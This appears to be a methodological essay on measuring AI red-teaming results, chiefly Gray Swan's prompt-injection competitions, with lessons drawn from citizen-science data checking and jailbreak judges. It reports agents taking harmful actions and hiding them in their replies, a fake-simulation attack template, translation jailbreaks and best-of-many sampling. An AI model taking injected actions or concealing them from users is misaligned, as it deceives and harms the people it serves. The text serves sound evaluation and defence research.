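Requiring concealment widens the relative gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in its reply in about 53% of those, which gives its 8.5% success rate. Claude concealed the action in about 24% of the attempts where it took it, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of all attempts. Gemini was about eight times as likely as Claude to take the harmful action, but 17 times as likely to both take it and conceal it.

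The organisers identified copies by computing a short fingerprint of each attack text, then removed repeats against the same model and scenario. Changing a single character produces a new fingerprint, so lightly edited copies stayed in. Removing exact copies can also distort success rates, because a model's replies vary and sending the same text again is a real way of attacking it. A text that worked once in ten tries has a success rate of 10%, but after the clean-up its rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on which record is kept.

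### Which total to divide by

The 8,648 successes in the 2026 competition were 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions, but neither rate measures the models alone.

Participants read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for a verdict, and they submitted about one in four. The success rate per submission therefore depends heavily on how cautious they were. If everyone had submitted only when certain, it would have approached 100% without any model becoming weaker. The success rate per attempt avoids this problem, but it is best read as a minimum because it counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, including any successes that participants overlooked or didn't bother to claim.

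Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%. (The other four scenarios belonged to a trial wave.) The 35% may be more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent read their email, because an attacker needs only one scenario that works. However, all 22 models in the spring 2025 competition scored 100% on this measure, so it can't be used to rank them.

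Even within one competition, it can be unclear what total a success rate is divided by. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the spring 2025 event, defines the success rate as successes divided by user sessions and reports 12.7% overall. Gray Swan's table gives 3.5% for the same event. The two figures would agree if sessions contained 3.7 attempts on average. The paper may also have averaged the scenarios equally, which would give easy scenarios more weight than a simple count of attempts does. The paper does not reconcile the figures, and quoting 12.7% as the chance that an attack works would overstate that chance almost fourfold.

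### Who attacked which model

Now suppose everyone calculates success rates per attempt. Two models are equally weak, so a skilled attacker succeeds against either one 4% of the time and a novice 0.5% of the time. On model A, skilled people happen to make 80% of the attempts, so its success rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or 3.3%. On model B, they make 20% of the attempts, and its rate is 1.2%. A ranking based on these rates would show A as nearly three times as vulnerable as B.

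Participants' choices can even reverse the ranking. If A were the stronger model, with attack success rates of 3% for skilled people and 0.4% for novices, the same mix of attackers would still give it an overall rate of about 2.5%, twice B's. More attempts wouldn't help, since a million of them in the same proportions would only make the same wrong answer more precise.

Gaps in skill of this size do occur. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 11 challenges run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. All 124 teams that solved at least ten challenges tried the final one, and 73 (59%) solved it. Of the 93 other active teams, 46 tried it and one of those 46 (2%) succeeded. The comparison is somewhat circular because the final challenge counts towards the ten, but this makes little difference, since 72 of the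 73 teams had also solved all the other challenges.

Timing can have a similar effect. Gray Swan added o3 near the end of the spring 2025 competition, when participants already had weeks of practice and attacks that worked on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated o3's rate. In the 2026 competition, GPT-5.1 was available only in the last wave.

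Random names solve only part of this problem. They stop people from seeking out or avoiding a famous model, but participants could still notice from the responses that one anonymous agent was easy to break, and stay with it. The totals suggest that they did something like this. An even split would have given each of the 13 models about 20,900 attempts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 and Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, only 12,000. In spring 2025, the hard models had attracted the most attempts. Difficulty evidently affects which targets participants choose, but whether it attracts or deters them probably depends on the rules of the contest.

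### Many attempts from the same few people

The overall success rate of 3.2% comes from 271,588 attempts, but attempts by the same person aren't independent. A participant who has found a good trick uses it again and again, while one who hasn't keeps failing. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval (a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies) assumes that all attempts are independent, so the margin it gives, less than 0.1 percentage points either way, is too small.

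Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, which is 0 if a person's attempts are no more alike than attempts by different people and 1 if they all turn out the same way. If each person makes *m* attempts and the correlation is *r*, the interval should be the square root of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times as wide as it would be if the attempts were independent. With 464 people averaging about 585 attempts and a correlation of just 0.05, the sum is about 30, so the interval should be about 5.5 times as wide, and the 271,588 attempts carry as much information as about 9,000 independent ones.

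Nobody has published the real correlation, and 0.05 is only a plausible guess. At 0.01, the interval would still have to be 2.6 times as wide. The calculation also assumes that everyone made the same number of attempts, but the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. If they shared that 88% equally, each made nearly 4,800 attempts, while the other 414 people averaged about 79. With a correlation of 0.05, the interval should then be more than 14 times as wide.

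Dziemian and colleagues report confidence intervals for the success rate of 4.68% to 4.96% for tool use, 2.96% to 3.31% for computer use and 2.41% to 2.62% for coding. They don't state a method, but the widths match what the ordinary formula gives for about 213,000 independent attempts in total, so the intervals seem to ignore clustering. The three reported intervals don't overlap. If the 50 busiest people made 88% of the attempts in each setting, and the correlation is again 0.05, the intervals widen to roughly 3.6% to 6.0%, 2.2% to 4.1% and 1.7% to 3.4%. Tool use is still more vulnerable than coding, but the interval for computer use now overlaps both of the others.

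Successes were less concentrated among the top participants in the spring 2025 competition. The top ten, out of nearly 2,000 people, together made 8,955 unique breaks, about 14% of all successes.

### The case for the ranking

Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven, that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, and that the absolute rates do not measure how secure a model would be in real use. They still argue that the models' ranking reflects differences between the models themselves. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and those with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates. Successes against each model also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, so the ranking was much the same early and late.

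The number of attackers is weak evidence. In the worked example, models A and B could each have had 150 attackers and still scored 3.3% and 1.2%, because the success rate depends on how many attempts the skilled attackers made. The 150 attackers were also not the same people for every model. With 464 participants and 13 models, 150 attackers per model would imply that the average participant attacked about four models.

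Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, takes the steady rise in successes to mean that more effort always produced more successes, with no sign of a plateau. That seems right, but a constant mix of skilled people and novices also produces a steady rise, so the rise alone doesn't show whether a model was weak or its attackers were skilled. The rise also wasn't entirely steady. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models, successes came faster somewhere between the 4,000th and the 9,000th attempt, perhaps because somebody had found a good method and people were reusing it.

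One participant could change a model's measured success rate. The researchers looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and found five. The largest, which presented the agent with a fake simulation and a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the four largest families was the work of one person. Jumps in the number of successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of such templates. If their inventors had tried them on other models, those models' rates might have jumped instead.

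The best evidence for the ranking comes from a test run after the competition. The researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, against all 13 models and two others. They didn't run the computer-use attacks on models that couldn't read images. This tests transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was made for. It also removes the effect of participants choosing their targets, since nearly every model is tested with the same attacks the same number of times.

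Claude Opus 4.5 was again the strongest by a wide margin, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding, followed by the other Claude models, Grok 4 and the GPT models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by some distance the worst in the competition, was no longer last. 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% against Nova 1 Premier. Its last place in the competition was therefore probably due partly to the people who attacked it or to the choice of scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on computer-use tasks was 16.2%, and three of the other models weren't tested on those tasks because they couldn't process images.

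The rerun also has biases. Most of the attacks had first succeeded against weak models, with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, and each model was also retested on the attacks that had already worked on it. Attacks often failed when repeated on their original targets, but at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, about the same share as on several of the weaker models. If half of its 44 original attacks worked again on Claude Opus 4.5, they account for about a third of all its failures in the rerun. Its failure rate on attacks made for other models was therefore below the overall 2.5%.

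Attacks also transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. Differences in who attacked which model would not easily explain this. If Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL 235B were equally weak and had only drawn different participants, attacks should have transferred about equally well in both directions.

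The evidence supports the ranking at its extremes but not in its details. If each model had 145 attackers who made equal numbers of attempts, with a correlation of 0.05, the interval would be about 7.4% to 9.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.2% to 0.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, so chance can't account for the gap. A difference in attackers' skill could explain it only if hardly anyone competent had tried to break Claude Opus 4.5, which the rerun makes very unlikely. With an average number of attempts on each model, the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) has a margin of error of 0.2 points if attempts are independent and about 0.6 if they cluster. Dziemian and colleagues treat the order within the Claude family as a sign that robustness improves with capability, but the competition alone can't show that for these two models.

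### When two rates are comparable at all

Everything so far assumes that the rates being compared estimate the same quantity, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. In their main example, this assumption fails because the attacks get different numbers of tries. A published study compared two ways of attacking Llama 2 13B. One method searched for a string of characters to add to the request, then took a single reply. The other left the request unchanged, varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and counted the best of 392 replies to each request. The second method scored 89% and the first 31%, and the study concluded that the second was more effective.

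An attack that gets 392 replies may succeed because of the number of tries rather than the quality of the method. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to a smaller version of the model, 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies very random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised methods had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may come from repeated tries.

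Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna by changing the test setup. Using 50 harmful requests, they compared an attack that rewrote the request repeatedly with one that wrapped it in a science-fiction story. With five separate rewriting searches against a single story, rewriting led by 32 percentage points. When the researchers cut rewriting to one search and allowed the story five replies, so that each had at most five candidates, rewriting trailed by 50 points. They had changed both the number of tries and the way the search worked, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of tries alone. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found that the same commercial models ranked differently in tests with one message than in tests with several.

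The only way to know how a model holds up against 100 attempts is to make all 100. The result can't be calculated from the success rate for one attempt, because repeated attempts aren't independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a set of strong attacks assembled by Gray Swan got through to that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have risen to 38% after ten and 99% after 100. It rose more slowly, presumably because some targets give way quickly and others hardly ever do.

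The same model scored 0.5% in the open competition. These figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.5% to 63%, can all be correct because they measure different things. Newer results sometimes state the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

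Agents may well have become safer between Gray Swan's two competitions, but comparing the success rates can't show it. In spring 2025, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. In the 2026 competition, which tested only indirect prompt injections, the rate was 3.2%. The 27.1% is either a share of sessions or an average over scenarios, while the 3.2% is a share of attempts. The later competition also used different models and scenarios, and it required attackers to hide what they had done.

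Even when two success rates estimate the same quantity, comparing them requires a judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models. Otherwise, the judge's errors can make equally vulnerable models appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues add that organisers often can't correct such problems afterwards unless they logged the data in great detail. They object to comparing models using data that wasn't collected for that purpose, but not to competitions meant to discover new failures.

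### Designing a fairer comparison

Clinical trials address a similar selection problem by assigning treatments at random, so that sicker patients don't end up concentrated in one group. A red teaming competition could likewise assign each participant a model and a scenario at random. Skilled participants would then be spread evenly across models and scenarios, on average, and differences in success rates between models would reflect the models themselves.

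Equal effort also matters. If each of the 464 participants in the 2026 competition had made exactly 20 attempts on each of the 13 models, the total would have been about 121,000 attempts, less than half the actual number. Assuming a correlation of 0.05 between a participant's attempts on the same model, the attempts on each model would have carried as much information as about 4,800 independent ones. In the real competition, each model's roughly 20,900 attempts were equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones if its attackers all made the same number of attempts, and to fewer if they didn't. Every participant would also have attacked every model, so the organisers could have compared each person's results across models.

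However, people enter competitions to win or because a particular puzzle interests them, so many would drop out if they had to make 260 attempts at assigned targets on a fixed schedule. Those who stayed might not be typical. Assigned targets also leave little room for discovery. A contest could therefore start with a short assigned round, then let participants choose from all the targets, and report the results of each round separately.

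When participants have already chosen their own targets, reporting results by participant would restore some of the comparability between models. An analyst could calculate each person's success rate on each model and average over people, so that someone with 5,000 attempts counts no more than someone with 50. For confidence intervals, the analyst would repeatedly draw random sets of participants, with all their attempts, and see how much the ranking changes. A simpler check is to leave out the ten most active people and rank the models again. If the order changes, the original ranking depended mostly on those ten people.

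Very few organisations can run these checks on the 2026 data. Gray Swan published its testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B that had failed against every closed model. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones. Only the UK institute and CAISI received the full set. There are good reasons not to publish thousands of working attacks, but a table of attempts and successes for each model and anonymous participant would let outsiders test the ranking without revealing any attack text.

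Organisers could also report how many attempts people needed before their first success. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, and it isn't affected by what participants do after they first succeed. But it is hard to decide how to count people who give up. Suppose 100 people attack a model and 40 succeed within 20 attempts. Of the other 60, 30 then quit and 30 carry on, and 15 of those who carry on succeed by attempt 100. In total, 55% of people broke the model. But half of those who persisted past attempt 20 succeeded, so if the quitters were similar, 70% would have broken it by attempt 100 had nobody quit. Medical researchers use this method for patients who leave a trial early. It assumes that the quitters would have done as well as those who persisted, but they may well have been less skilled or had reason to think they were getting nowhere.

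Researchers who measure effort in hours instead of attempts must also choose when to start the clock. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, the median team took 13.6 hours to solve its first challenge, counting from the start of the event, but about 20 minutes counting from when it opened a challenge. The longer figure mostly reflects people being asleep, at work or in another time zone.

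These precautions are becoming more important as the number of capable attackers falls. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a new contest on indirect prompt injection with $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that attacking agents now takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. In the company's first competition, in 2024, participants broke some models within minutes and others only after many hours, differences so large that even quite uneven effort would not have hidden them. When models are harder to break and fewer people can break them, a handful of participants can determine how the models rank.

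## How citizen science checks the work of volunteers

Citizen science is research in which volunteers collect or sort the data. Its organisers, like anyone who has to judge tens of thousands of submitted attacks, don't have enough experts to check every item and must rely on people whose error rates are unknown in advance. *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) reviews a wide range of ecological projects and reports that volunteers typically name the right species 70% to 95% of the time. Professionals make mistakes too, and in one plant survey they were right 88% of the time. Successful projects usually combine several methods to get usable data from these judgements.

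### Several judges and a vote

In the Snapshot Serengeti project, automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park photographed passing animals, and more than 28,000 volunteers named the species on a website without being tested first. An average of 27 volunteers classified each image, and the project accepted the most common answer. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) compared the accepted answers with those of experts on 3,829 randomly chosen images and found that 97.9% matched. Single volunteers were right about 85% of the time. Single experts were right 96.6% of the time, because people who go through thousands of photographs get tired and click the wrong button. The volunteers' combined answer was therefore slightly more accurate than a single expert's.

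The 97.9% figure covers only images in which volunteers typically reported one species. An earlier paper on the project, *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, used a larger set of 4,149 images and found 96.6% agreement.

Accuracy rose more slowly as volunteers were added, from about 90% with five per image to 95% with ten and 98% with 20. If volunteers made their mistakes independently, five people who are each right 85% of the time would reach the correct answer at least 97% of the time. The real figure was lower because some images are hard and many people get them wrong. A consensus of "giraffe" was always right, but "jackal" was right only 70% of the time and "aardwolf" only half the time. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, which are extremely rare, accuracy stayed low even with 30 volunteers. Swanson and colleagues suggest that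 people get little practice with rare animals and are especially eager to report them. A high average can hide poor accuracy on rare cases, which may matter most in red teaming.

The votes also show which answers to doubt. Swanson and colleagues scored each image from 0, when everyone agreed, to 1, when the votes split equally among all the species named. A nine-to-one split between two species scores 0.47, and an eight-to-two split scores 0.72. The volunteers' answers were correct for 99.8% of the images that scored below 0.5, compared with 71% of those above 0.75. Experts could therefore concentrate on the disputed images.

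In Galaxy Zoo, about 100,000 volunteers sorted nearly 900,000 galaxies by shape. Each galaxy received about 38 votes and entered the "clean" catalogue only if 80% of them agreed, a rule that left out about two thirds of the galaxies. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, compared this catalogue with three made by professionals and found better than 90% agreement in most cases. Volunteers and one astronomer disagreed about which way the arms of ten spiral galaxies turned, and a second look showed that the astronomer had been wrong about all ten.

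Voting can't correct a mistake that most people share. Galaxy Zoo's clean catalogue contained 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. In a second *Galaxy Zoo* paper, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) tested whether the gap was real by showing volunteers mirror images. Mirroring would have turned a real surplus of anticlockwise galaxies into a surplus of clockwise ones, but volunteers still classified more galaxies as anticlockwise. When the researchers took a random sample and kept only galaxies that passed the 80% test both before and after mirroring, they had 739 of each kind. The surplus came from the volunteers' perception or the design of the website, and more votes would only have made it look more certain. Organisers of red teaming could test their judges in a similar way by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the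 model's name, and seeing whether the verdicts change.

### Gold-standard items and training

A gold-standard item is a case whose correct answer is already known, so it can be used to measure a judge's accuracy. Space Warps, another astronomy project, relied heavily on such items. Its 37,000 volunteers searched 430,000 images of the sky for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose mass bends the light of something behind them. Astronomers expected only about 100 lenses in the whole set. Marshall, Verma and colleagues (2015) explain in *Space Warps* that the organisers mixed in images with simulated lenses and images that experts had found to contain no lenses. These made up two in five of the first images a volunteer saw, and later one in ten. Volunteers learned immediately whether they had judged these images correctly, so the images both trained and tested them.

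For each volunteer, the software tracked the share of simulated lenses they spotted and the share of empty images they recognised as empty, and used both to interpret their answers on new images. If a volunteer is right 90% of the time on both kinds of image, they are nine times as likely to answer "lens" when there is one as when there isn't, so the answer multiplies the odds of a lens by nine. Because the odds start at about one in 5,000, a single "lens" answer leaves them below one in 500. Six such volunteers in a row would have to answer "lens" before the probability passed 95%, the level at which Space Warps counted an image as a detection.

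The system found about 90% of the simulated lenses and rarely mistook an empty image for a lens. When Marshall and colleagues reran the analysis with every volunteer counting equally, the share of simulated lenses found never reached 80% in the first round of the search or 60% in the harder second round. The software could also use a volunteer who was always wrong, by reversing their answers.

A judge's score on gold-standard items applies only to similar cases. The Space Warps organisers had removed the faintest simulated lenses, so they expected volunteers to find a smaller share of the real lenses than of the simulated ones. *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI* (2020) describes a later search that included both easy and hard simulated lenses. Volunteers gave 90% of the easy ones a better than even chance of being real, but only a third of the hard ones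 made the list of promising candidates.

Test items should also include some that resemble what volunteers are looking for but aren't. According to *Space Warps II. New Gravitational Lens Candidates from the CFHTLS* (2015), the second round of the original search used 500 "impostors", such as spiral galaxies that resemble lenses. In red teaming, an impostor would be a reply that sounds dangerous but contains nothing anyone could use to cause harm.

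Practice seems to help too. Kosmala and colleagues report that new Snapshot Serengeti volunteers were right 78.5% of the time, while most of those who had classified hundreds of images were right more than 90% of the time. Some of this difference may be because less able volunteers quit sooner. BeeWatch, a bee identification project, provides better evidence that training works, since feedback from experts made its volunteers more accurate and more likely to stay.

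### The Dawid–Skene model

Gold-standard items take time to prepare, and sometimes there are none. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how accurate each judge is without knowing any of the answers. There are two sets of unknowns, the true answer for each item and an error rate for each judge. Anyone who knew the answers could count each judge's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the most probable answers. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes how the method alternates between the two:

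1. Start with a rough set of answers, such as the majority verdict on each item.
2. Compare each judge's verdicts with the current answers to estimate that judge's error rate.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The full model gives each judge a separate error rate for each possible true answer, as Space Warps did. The examples below use a simpler version with one error rate per judge.

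Step 3 can overrule a majority. Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time and says an attack failed, while judges B and C are each right 60% of the time and say it succeeded. If the attack succeeded, only A was wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. If it failed, only A was right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If success and failure were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the attack succeeded is 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.144), or 20%.

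Even odds overstate the attacker's chance of success. In the March 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection, only 12.8% of submissions succeeded. Starting from that figure, the same three verdicts give a probability of about 3.5% that the submission succeeded.

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that this calculation is equivalent to a weighted vote. Each judge's weight is the logarithm of the odds that they are right. A's weight is 2.20 and B and C each have a weight of 0.41, so it would take six judges like B to outvote A.

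The method can estimate these error rates from the verdicts alone. Suppose A, B and C judge 100 attempts, half of which succeeded, and their verdicts occur in exactly the proportions expected from their accuracy. The table shows how often each pattern of verdicts occurs and how likely the majority is to be right, according to the method's first and last calculations.

| Verdicts | Attempts | Majority right, first calculation | Majority right, last calculation |
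|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three agree | 34 | 98% | 95% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 18 | 69% | 20% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 24 | 82% | 90% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 24 | 82% | 90% |

A matches the majority on 82 attempts, and B and C match it on 76 each, so at first the three look about equally good. But A agrees with each of the others on 58 attempts, while B and C agree with each other on only 52, barely more often than they would by chance. The best explanation is that A is usually right and the other two are often guessing. By the sixth round, the method accepts A's answer even when B and C both disagree with it. Its estimates of their accuracy eventually reach the correct figures of 90% for A and 60% each for B and C.

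With only two judges, we can observe only how often they agree, which can't show which of them is better. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two AI models to classify comments in computer code, and addressed this problem by starting the method from 400 items that people had already labelled.

A more serious weakness is that the method assumes judges make mistakes independently. Suppose C copies B, so the two agree on all 100 attempts and always form the majority. The method then estimates that B and C are never wrong and that A is right only 58% of the time, which is the reverse of the truth. Simple voting would also accept B and C's answers, but it wouldn't rate them as infallible. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes more generally that majority voting is more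 robust when a model's assumptions are false. Copying is a realistic worry because Space Warps volunteers could read other people's opinions on a forum before answering.

Simpler weighting schemes have the same problem. Galaxy Zoo tried giving more weight to people who usually agreed with the majority, but Lintott and colleagues warned that people can agree on a wrong answer. Land and colleagues found that the weights made no significant difference to their results and went back to counting everyone equally. Kosmala and colleagues report that on Snapshot Serengeti, weighting people by how often they agreed with others raised accuracy from 96.4% to 98.6%. How much weighting helps probably depends on how much the judges differ in skill.

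### Filters and expert review

A project can't use votes to check a sighting when only one person saw the bird. eBird, a database run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, receives sightings from birdwatchers worldwide, most without a photograph. Local experts set a maximum count for each species by place and time of year, and software flags any report that exceeds it. For example, a report of 11 Chihuahuan ravens in Lubbock County, Texas, would go to a volunteer reviewer, who looks at the observer's notes, photographs or recordings and may ask for more information. Filters like this save reviewers a lot of work. In FeederWatch, a similar project cited by Kosmala and colleagues, only 1.3% of observations needed expert review over three years.

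A filter catches only errors that look unlikely. For *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Streby et al. (2026) submitted invented sightings to eBird in 2017 from 196 invented birdwatchers. eBird accepted all 19,295 sightings that were within its filters' limits, and 27 of 93 that were slightly out of range or season.

Streby and colleagues' data can't establish their conclusion that eBird would reject at least 71% of true sightings of this unexpected kind. Every sighting was false and came with a stock phrase as evidence, whereas a real observer might have had a photograph. No reviewer seems to have looked at some of the sightings they count as rejected. The finding about expected birds is stronger because it shows directly that plausible made-up sightings get through, though it doesn't show how common they are. UC Davis' *Can Citizen Science be Trusted?* reports that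 data from eBird and another platform, iNaturalist, reproduced the known seasonal movements of birds in northern California and Nevada, which would be unlikely if most reports were wrong.

A filter that sent experts only the surprising red teaming reports would have the same flaw. False reports of well-known weaknesses would pass unchecked, and real discoveries would be delayed until an expert reviewed them. Organisers could catch some of the false reports by also sending experts a random sample of the unsurprising reports.

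### When finding nothing counts as evidence

If a birdwatcher reports only three interesting birds, nobody can tell which other species were absent. Bird surveys therefore ask for complete checklists, in which observers list every species they could identify and record how long they watched and how far they travelled. A species missing from a complete checklist is one the observer would have reported if they had found it.

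A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of absence when the observer was more likely to find the species if it was there. Kosmala and colleagues cite a study in which experienced observers flew over Alaska in ideal conditions and recorded only 68% of the moose known to be present. At that rate, one flight has a 32% chance of missing a particular moose, and three independent flights have about a 3% chance of all missing it. Three flights that find nothing are therefore good evidence that the moose isn't there, but a lack of reported sightings is not evidence if we don't know whether anyone flew.

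Effort records also have to be precise. eBird hides any checklist that covers more than 50 miles on land, because nobody can tell where along the route the birds were. If one person submits two checklists for the same outing, reviewers hide one so that the same effort doesn't count twice.

In red teaming, a comparable record would include the model version a participant attacked, the harm they were trying to cause, the methods they used, and the number of attempts and amount of time they spent. Organisers would also need to know how likely participants are to find a weakness that exists. They could measure this by planting one, much as Space Warps planted lenses. Suppose 30 of 100 participants find a planted weakness within an hour. Ten similar participants, working independently for an hour each, would have about a 3% chance (0.7 to the power of 10) of all missing another weakness that was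 equally easy to find. This estimate does not apply to weaknesses that are harder to find than the planted one.

### How well the methods carry over to red teaming

Citizen science projects usually rely on three conditions that red teaming may not meet: volunteers don't profit from what they report, observing something doesn't cause it to change, and there is a correct answer about what was observed.

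A Snapshot Serengeti volunteer gains nothing by calling a zebra a lion, and Galaxy Zoo found only 36 suspicious users, less than 0.05% of the total. eBird users have more reason to misreport, because eBird ranks them and offers prizes, as Streby and colleagues point out. In a red teaming contest, participants earn money or points when the judge decides that they succeeded, so their own claims of success can't count as votes. Voting still works if the judges have no stake in the result and don't know who made each submission, but not if competitors judge each other, because they could vote down their rivals or trade favours. Weighting votes by how often each person agrees with the others is even riskier, since a group that votes together would look highly accurate, like B and C above.

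When money is at stake, gold-standard items work only if judges can't recognise them. Otherwise a dishonest judge could answer those items correctly, earn a high weight and lie about the rest. Effort records stay reliable if the software makes them automatically, though they may miss practice done elsewhere, which was possible with the open model at DEF CON in 2024. Rules that allow one vote per person need identity checks, since eBird apparently never noticed the 196 fake accounts. Detailed training on what the judge accepts makes judges more consistent, but it can also teach participants to satisfy the judge without exposing a real weakness.

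A developer who learns of an attack may change the model within days, and even an unchanged model can respond differently to the same input. Animals do move, and in some regions eBird's experts update their filters every week, but a volunteer's identification doesn't change an animal's species. Voting still works for attacks on AI models as long as the judges look at a stored record of the attack, which doesn't change. Dawid–Skene and gold-standard items also work on stored records, although organisers need new test items when attackers adopt new methods. Effort records apply only to the model version they describe, so a thousand failed attempts on last month's model can't simply count towards a clean result for this month's. Filters that experts built from past results also go out of date when the model changes.

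The third condition holds for some kinds of attack but not for others. Whether an agent sent an email is a factual question, like whether a photograph shows a giraffe, although the record may be unclear. Experts couldn't identify 0.8% of the Serengeti photographs, and these caused more than a third of the vote's errors because volunteers couldn't mark an image as impossible to identify. For a question such as whether a reply demeans a group of people, however, two careful judges can read the same words and apply different standards.

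Gold-standard items on such questions measure only how far a judge agrees with whoever wrote the answers. Dawid–Skene is worse, because it treats every disagreement as somebody's mistake. Suppose eight of ten judges see nothing wrong with a stereotype, and the two who belong to the group it describes object every time. The model will rate those two as unreliable and give their objections less weight. They would also lose a simple vote, but publishing the eight-to-two count would at least record their objections. Sending disputed items to experts still makes sense, but on a question like this the experts have to decide what should count as harm under the rules.

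## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A verdict on an attack is correct if it matches the result of carefully applying the published rules to the full record. Rules are often vague because "success" can mean that the model did what the attacker asked (compliance), that its answer was right and detailed enough to be useful (accuracy), or that the content could hurt someone (harm).

A reply can pass one of the tests of compliance, accuracy and harm and fail another. Souly, Lu and colleagues point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that a well-known set of forbidden requests includes one for ideas on using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places. A good answer to it is compliant and accurate but hardly harmful. A model that agrees to explain a crime and then writes nonsense has complied without being accurate. A model that answers an innocent question with an insulting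 stereotype has caused harm, even though the question gave it no reason to refuse.

Organisers can reasonably pick any of the three. A developer checking whether its refusal training works may care only about compliance, while someone estimating real danger needs all three. If a judge gives only a single yes or no, readers have to guess which one it measured.

### Empty jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack that translated forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic. Its inventors had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed the start of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. In the rerun, the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

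The team then built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden questions with checkable answers and an AI judge to score the replies. A refusal scores 0. The judge rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and averages them. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or 0.5.

To test the judge, the team had five hired labellers rate 1,361 replies and took the median rating for each reply as the right answer. The table compares some automated judges with these ratings. Bias is the judge's average score minus the labellers', so a positive figure means the judge overstated success.

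| Judge | Bias | Average size of error | Same, for replies people rated above zero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT with written rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

The phrase search counted every reply without a stock refusal as a success, and it overstated success by almost half the scale. The moderation filter had a smaller average error than GPT-4 Judge, but only because it rarely flagged anything and many replies were harmless. Its error was 0.761 on the replies that people considered at least partly harmful.

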